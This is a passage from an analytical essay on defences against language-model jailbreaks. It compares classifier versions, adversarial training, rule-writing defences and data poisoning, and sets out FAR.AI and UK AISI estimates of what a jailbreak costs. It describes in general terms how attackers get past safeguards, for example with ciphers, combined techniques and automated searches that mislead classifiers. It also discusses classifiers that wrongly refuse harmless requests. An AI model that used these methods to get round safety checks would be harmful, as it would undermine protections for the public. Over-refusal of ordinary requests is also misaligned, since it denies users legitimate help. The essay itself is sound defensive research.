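Editing the list helps more with a new dangerous topic than with a new exploit for an old one, because the list describes what people may ask for, not how they might disguise it. To stop a new exploit, developers need either examples of the disguise, as in rapid response, or a different design. Cunningham and colleagues changed the design so that their classifier reads questions and answers together.

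Their final version adds *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal representations. These take almost no extra computing because the model produces the representations anyway. The drawback is that developers presumably have to train new probes for each new model, whereas a separate text classifier can stay in place. OwnYourAI, a vendor that reproduces the results, gives these figures for successive versions:

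| Version | Added computing, relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Questions and answers together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| With probes | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The version with probes needs much less extra computing. It adds less than 1%, if the first row has the 23.7% overhead that Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives for the first generation.

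The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. Its rate of high-risk attacks is consistent with testers finding one in about 198,000 queries. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found between three and four on average in that many queries, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new designs, and no attack on the final version got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

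Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals can be mistakes, because these classifiers are meant to detect requests about weapons, which may be much rarer than one in a thousand. If ten of a million daily prompts were real attacks and the system refused 500, at least 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when each mistake means only that a user loses one answer.

Anthropic's preliminary analysis in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) suggests that training a classifier on captured attacks may help it detect new ones from the same automated method, and that switching randomly between two similar classifiers may also help.

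### Training against an attacker that improves

A developer who waits for real attacks can only update a defence after they have happened. Some researchers therefore have a program invent attacks and train the defence on them, so that each side improves in response to the other. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an attacking program that collected strategies from public sources, combined and altered them, and kept those that worked on a small open model, growing its collection from 50 strategies to 200. Meanwhile, a classifier was trained for 20 rounds, each time on attacks aimed at its current version.

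Nine-tenths of the training prompts were harmless, and half of those were disguised. The disguised harmless prompts kept the classifier from treating every strange-looking prompt as an attack. Without them, the share of harmless requests it let through on one difficult test fell from 80% to 59%.

The researchers compared the full method with simpler ones that used the same amount of training data.

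| How the researchers produced the attacks | Harmful prompts caught, average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| In advance, with the final 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| Against the current classifier, with a fixed 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Against the current classifier, with a fixed 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| With growing strategies, but no feedback from the classifier to guide them | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

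The full method missed 5.0% of harmful prompts, about half as many as training on attacks made in advance did. Roughly half of this improvement came from aiming the attacks at the current classifier, and the rest from letting the attacker's strategies grow.

Entirely new kinds of attack were harder to stop. Qi and colleagues left some families of attack out of training and tested successive versions of the classifier on them. The success rate per prompt fell from 54% to 26%, compared with 49% for a classifier trained against a fixed set of 50 strategies. The training therefore helped against unfamiliar methods, but about a quarter of those prompts still got through, even though the attacker had not adapted any of them to the classifier.

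The classifier allowed nearly 100% of ordinary harmless questions. That figure is too vague to show whether a company could use the classifier, since allowing 99% instead of 99.9% would cause 9,000 more false alarms a day in the earlier example. Many of the questions were also school science and arithmetic problems, which are easier to recognise as harmless than a nurse's question about an overdose.

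### Rules written after each failure

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that updates without retraining. After each answer, a language model judges whether an attack has succeeded. If so, it writes a rule that describes the disguise but not the harmful topic, and the system refuses later prompts that use the same disguise. In the bookshop, if a story about a dying reader who must know the ending worked once, the system would write a rule against such stories that applied to every novel.

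The experiments tested the system on three models and four families of attack, with 520 harmful requests per family. On the small model Qwen 2.5, the system lowered one family's success rate from 57.0% to 1.4%, while a rival system with several cooperating models lowered it only to 18.3%. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate fell to nearly zero after the first 20 prompts of each family.

The test made learning easy because each stream contained only one family of attacks, so once the system had written a rule for a disguise, every later prompt used that same disguise. Hu and Hooi write that the system also withstands an adaptive attack that combines several disguises, but give no figures. Real attackers would mix and change disguises, and the first person to use a new one would still get an answer.

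The system makes about three times as many model calls as an unprotected chatbot and takes 1.43 times as long to answer. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill a process", refusals rose from 3.6% with no rules to 9.6% with rules for all four families. The paper's abstract nevertheless says refusals do not increase as rules accumulate. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the part that identifies disguises, not the number of rules, but that part's mistakes cause refusals only when there is a rule for them to trigger.

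### Do these gains hold against people?

Some evidence suggests that training a classifier against an attacking program also helps it catch prompts that people wrote. One of Qi and colleagues' nine benchmarks comes from the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023. The classifier caught 95.2% of the prompts in this benchmark, compared with 80.4% for the model it was trained from. But the attacking program gathered strategies from public sources, so the classifier may have been trained on some of the same exploits. The people who wrote the prompts also could not revise them against the classifier.

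Two earlier projects had also trained defences against simulated attackers that improved. When Qi and colleagues ran their own attacker against the resulting models, it succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests within 60 queries. Training against one attacker had given the models little protection against a better one, and there is no obvious reason why human attackers should be easier to stop.

Automated tests and human attackers can produce very different results. Anthropic's first classifiers let through only 4.4% of jailbreak prompts in the automated test. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's 2025 post, the company then invited the public to attack a demonstration, and 339 people made over 300,000 attempts. The system held for five days, but four people eventually passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak.

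The 4.4% is an average over many prompts, most of them poor, while the demonstration shows what the best attackers can do in several days. Automated training probably reduces the number of successful attacks from people who copy or lightly edit known prompts, but it is much less clear that it slows down experts.

Researchers could have the same people attack two classifiers, one trained on fixed attacks and the other against an improving attacker, without telling them which is which, and compare how many hours they take to break each one. Neither of the 2026 experiments included human attackers. The successive versions of Anthropic's classifier come closest to this comparison because people attacked all of them, but Anthropic's testers found very few high-risk attacks on the newer versions.

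### Poisoned training data

A system that learns from its users also lets attackers influence what it learns. With self-labelling, an attacker can do this without breaking into the company, because the company itself adds his prompts to the training data. Each attack that the detector misses is labelled harmless, which makes the next version more likely to miss similar attacks.

Piet and colleagues write that self-training did not poison their detector because jailbreaks changed slowly, by which they mean that the detector's own mistakes did not build up. Nobody in their data was trying to corrupt it, so the experiment can't show whether it would resist deliberate poisoning. The volume of traffic offers limited protection. A thousand planted prompts are a tiny part of seven million a week, but they may be most of the prompts that resemble a particular new exploit.

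Rapid response has a similar weakness, even though it starts from attacks that the developer has identified. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injections can corrupt the training data that the method generates, so that the updated classifier blocks harmless prompts or misses attacks. According to the paper, Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards.

Developers can limit the damage by testing each new version on a fixed set of trusted prompts before releasing it, though this won't reveal a gap that nobody thought to test. They can also check the detector's labels with a system such as active monitoring, which attackers can't retrain by sending it prompts because it doesn't learn from traffic. When Piet and colleagues used active monitoring to recheck every prompt that their detector had passed, the two systems together caught 99.9% of jailbreaks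 at a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker may still find an exploit that active monitoring misses.

Sangfor's staff confirm each new technique before the system trains on it, which should make poisoning harder but takes longer than automatic retraining. A company could compromise by temporarily blocking a suspected exploit while people check the examples. This would also block some harmless conversations for a few days, but it would keep mistaken or planted examples out of the classifier's training data.

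## What a successful jailbreak costs, model by model

Updating a classifier makes jailbreaks harder to find, but no published update has made a leading model unbreakable. Davies said in his 2025 talk that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it had tested. Those models would all get the same grade on a yes-or-no test, even though some took far longer to break than others.

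Cost also affects whether anyone bothers to attack. A customer of the bookshop won't spend $58 to learn who the murderer is when the novel costs $15, but a gang that expects to steal $100,000 would hardly notice the expense. An attack is worth making if

C < r × V

where C is the cost of finding a working jailbreak, V is what the model's unrestricted help would be worth to the attacker, and r is the share of that value left after the jailbreak. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game followed the same rule, except that his message lost no value when he disguised it.

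Researchers count the expert hours, queries or dollars needed for a successful jailbreak. Hours depend heavily on who is doing the work. Queries matter most when each one risks a ban. Dollars make models easy to compare, but published figures usually include only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time.

### Expert hours

All the figures in this table except the last come from Davies's talk.

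| What the Institute attacked | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A leading model | about 10 minutes |
| Another model, released six months later | over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| The latest models from different companies | about 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The team jailbroke the first model so quickly because it used a public attack it already knew. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

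Defences may have improved even though a 2025 model took seven hours to jailbreak and a 2026 model took six. The tests may have covered different subjects, and the attackers were improving. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. The Institute could separate the effect of better defences from that of better attacks by trying its new methods on old models and its old methods on new models.

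The hours also don't include the two years the testers had already spent attacking leading models. A newcomer would probably need far longer, at least until someone published a working attack.

### Investment matters more than ability

Davies credits progress against jailbreaks to targeted work by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training. He said that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to recognise harmful requests and become very hard to trick. He has not seen greater intelligence become the main reason for progress.

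Part of his evidence comes from a contest the Institute ran with Gray Swan. According to a summary published with the talk, a model's ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Comparing safeguards within a single model gives stronger evidence, because the model's general ability is the same. Breaking its biology safeguards took about 30 times as long as breaking the others. Companies have put much more work into biology safeguards, though biology questions may also be harder to jailbreak for other reasons.

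### FAR.AI's price comparison

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of jailbreaking four leading models. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72.

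| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert choices | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert did best in the same domains as the random search, so his experience mostly helped him exploit weaknesses that the search had also found.

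Almost none of this success came from harmful requests that the models would have answered anyway. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok answered 15 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none.

Biology was the exception for the weaker models. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5, and the random search found none in Gemini. Both companies' systems rejected most plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, but they rejected none of the plain cyber requests. This fits Davies's view that resistance follows investment. But Grok's system also rejected 39% of plain chemistry requests, and the random search still found chemistry jailbreaks. A filter that stops some plain requests may therefore do little against disguised ones.

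FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. But the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology.

All 360 requests were harmful, so the ranking also doesn't measure how often each model refuses harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can inconvenience ordinary users.

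### The average cost and the cost of a first success

The $58 is the roughly $3,700 spent testing random combinations on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks found. An attacker usually needs only one. If each combination costs k dollars to test and a share p of them work, testing N combinations costs Nk and finds about Np jailbreaks, so the average cost per jailbreak is k/p. In this simple case, an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first success also spends k/p on average.

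FAR.AI's cost estimates for a first successful jailbreak are higher than its averages. They range from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber on Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 on Gemini, excluding biology. On Grok, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains for a first success but the cheapest on average, at $24.

Part of the difference comes from how the attacker checks that a jailbreak works. FAR.AI's imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on about 100 to be reasonably sure they work three quarters of the time. Running the full test on every combination would raise the cost of his chemistry jailbreak for Grok from $102 to $719. A real attacker might check less and use the first combination that seemed to work.

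FAR.AI also raises the estimate when the successful combinations resemble one another. If ten combinations in a hundred work, it treats ten versions of one trick as harder to find than ten different tricks. But someone drawing at random from that hundred is equally likely to pick a working one in either case. The adjustment makes more sense for the developer, who could block all ten versions with one fix, or for an attacker whose collection may not include that trick.

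Depending on the first check's settings, the typical cost ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but the order of the models never changed. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the prices. The announcement's claim that both models broke "for under $300" is true of the averages but not of the estimated cost of a first success against Gemini. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

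### No successes in 1,000 tries

If 0.3% of the combinations worked, a thousand attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's test would detect. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so many could still work. The limit applies only to combinations of these 67 techniques. An attack that uses other techniques, or one that adapts to the model's replies, could succeed much more often.

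FAR.AI converts this limit into a cost of at least $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would spend that much on average if 0.3% of combinations worked, but could spend less, with a 26% chance of success within the first 100 combinations. The $14,200 figure also depends on how long FAR.AI searched, and would have roughly doubled after 2,000 failures.

### How the judge's mistakes affect the count

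FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record the threshold of 75%.

The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successful answers in a sample of 60. If these misses were spread evenly, a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% and fail the test. They can't have been spread evenly, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks in other models is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

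Nobody has measured how often the judge misses jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models. All 246 real jailbreaks in the human-checked sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge would have to be far worse on the other models to change the ranking, but it could have missed a few jailbreaks where FAR.AI reports none.

### GPT-5.6 Sol did well in one test and badly in another

The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 before its launch, some of them within hours. This account is second-hand, from *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. Callahan, in the trade outlet Forkast, also reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks. This result and FAR.AI's can both be right because the tests differed in almost every respect.

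| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Time of test | Week of 13 July 2026, after release | Before launch |
| Attacks | Fixed in advance | Developed during the tests |
| Task | Answering harmful requests in a chat | Long cyber tasks with tools |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

OpenAI reproduced the attacks that the Institute reported and took steps to block them, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. Another round of testing might still have found jailbreaks in the released version. If OpenAI fixed each round's jailbreaks before the next round, the testers kept finding new ones.

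The same contrast appears with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, while the Institute found one in six hours. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that would cost $900, much less than FAR.AI's figure of $14,200. The larger figure applies to one kind of search, and a skilled person may be able to find a jailbreak for less. But few people have the Institute's experience, and a criminal might lose their account before the six hours were up.

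OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks was far more expensive. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a type of AI processor. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, that comes to more than $700,000, but OpenAI can spread the cost over all its users.

### How an update changes the price

An update can make one attack useless while others still work but take more effort. Chu, Liu and colleagues tracked such changes in *JailbreakRadar* (2025) by attacking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. They used 160 forbidden questions and methods that didn't require access to the models' weights.

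On 16 February, OpenAI switched its default GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to a newer one. All but one of the attacks then became less effective. Jailbreaks copied from the internet and most of those that disguised a question in code or another language largely stopped working, but three automated methods that kept rewriting their prompts remained fairly effective. GPT-4's official version didn't change during the test, and only two attacks on it became less effective, both slightly.

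Shen and colleagues had already found that most shared jailbreaks failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but customers who used OpenAI's default kept getting the June version for another three months. How long a jailbreak lasts therefore depends both on when a company releases an improved model and on when it moves its customers to that model.

The update mainly increased the time attackers needed. Copying a known prompt took almost no time, whereas the three methods that still worked took an average of about one to three minutes per question on GPT-3.5. Chu and colleagues warn that these times are rough and depend on outside services.

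The team found a similar pattern when it put eight defences around nine models at once. Copied jailbreaks stopped working entirely, but four methods that didn't start from known jailbreaks still succeeded on 16% to 36% of questions. These models are now old, but the result shows that defences can stop the easiest attacks while others still work.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model answer badly. Researchers call this drop in answer quality the *jailbreak tax*. It can be large when the attacker writes a question in a cipher, because the model has to decode the question and solve it at the same time.

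In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy five of Anthropic's models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, given as much time as possible to reason, lost only 7.7%, mainly because stronger models are better at decoding ciphers.

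Attackers can't use all 28 jailbreaks, though, because Anthropic's classifiers block most of them. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology prompts. Complex ciphers got past the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the models' accuracy by roughly a third. The strongest attack, an automated search for text that misleads the classifier, got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The loss of accuracy is therefore still an obstacle for attackers who rely on ciphers, but hardly one for those who can run such a search.

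Small losses of accuracy add up in a long project. If a project has ten steps that must all go right, and an unrestricted model gets each one right 90% of the time, the project succeeds 35% of the time. If a jailbreak removes a third of the model's accuracy, each step succeeds 60% of the time and the project less than 1%. If it removes only 2%, the project still succeeds 28% of the time. This assumes that the attacker can't spot and correct mistakes, which is most realistic for a novice.

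Multiple-choice questions may understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance on such projects. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. But Penligent reports that the Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 did not seem to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right as long as some effective attacks barely reduce performance.

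### Moving to an easier model

An attacker who can't afford to break the best-defended model can try another. He gains most from the model with the highest r × V − C. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Value of its help after a jailbreak | Cost of the jailbreak | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, well defended | $10,000 | $14,000 | −$4,000 |
| Second-best model, poorly defended | $7,000 | $300 | $6,700 |
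| Open-weight model | $5,000 | almost nothing | almost $5,000 |

This attacker chooses the second-best model, so strengthening the best model's defences further would make no difference to him. If the second-best model's company raised the cost of a jailbreak to $14,000, he would switch to the open-weight model and gain about $1,700 less. A better defence therefore denies an attacker only the extra value that a model offers over the next one available.

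FAR.AI argues for this reason that the security of all leading models depends greatly on the weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that someone who tries several models may give up or attract attention before finding a vulnerable one. Whether companies stop such an attacker depends on whether they notice him and, if they ban him only from their own services, on how many other models he can reach. FAR.AI provides no data on how many attackers switch models or give up.

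However, its own researchers had to use open-weight models to rate their harmful test requests, because commercial models often refused. They also used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the requests and to produce sample answers for the judge to compare against. The commercial models' refusals didn't stop the work, though nobody checked whether the sample answers were accurate enough to help a criminal.

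According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies said there had been much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change. Stronger safeguards on commercial models may therefore do little more than inconvenience a determined attacker if an open-weight model can already do the task well.

Defences do more when the best models are far ahead of the rest. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning outscored an unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions, so an attacker may still do better with the stronger model, despite any performance lost to the jailbreak. If the stronger model's defences force him to use a weaker one, he loses that advantage until an equally capable model becomes easy to jailbreak or available for download.
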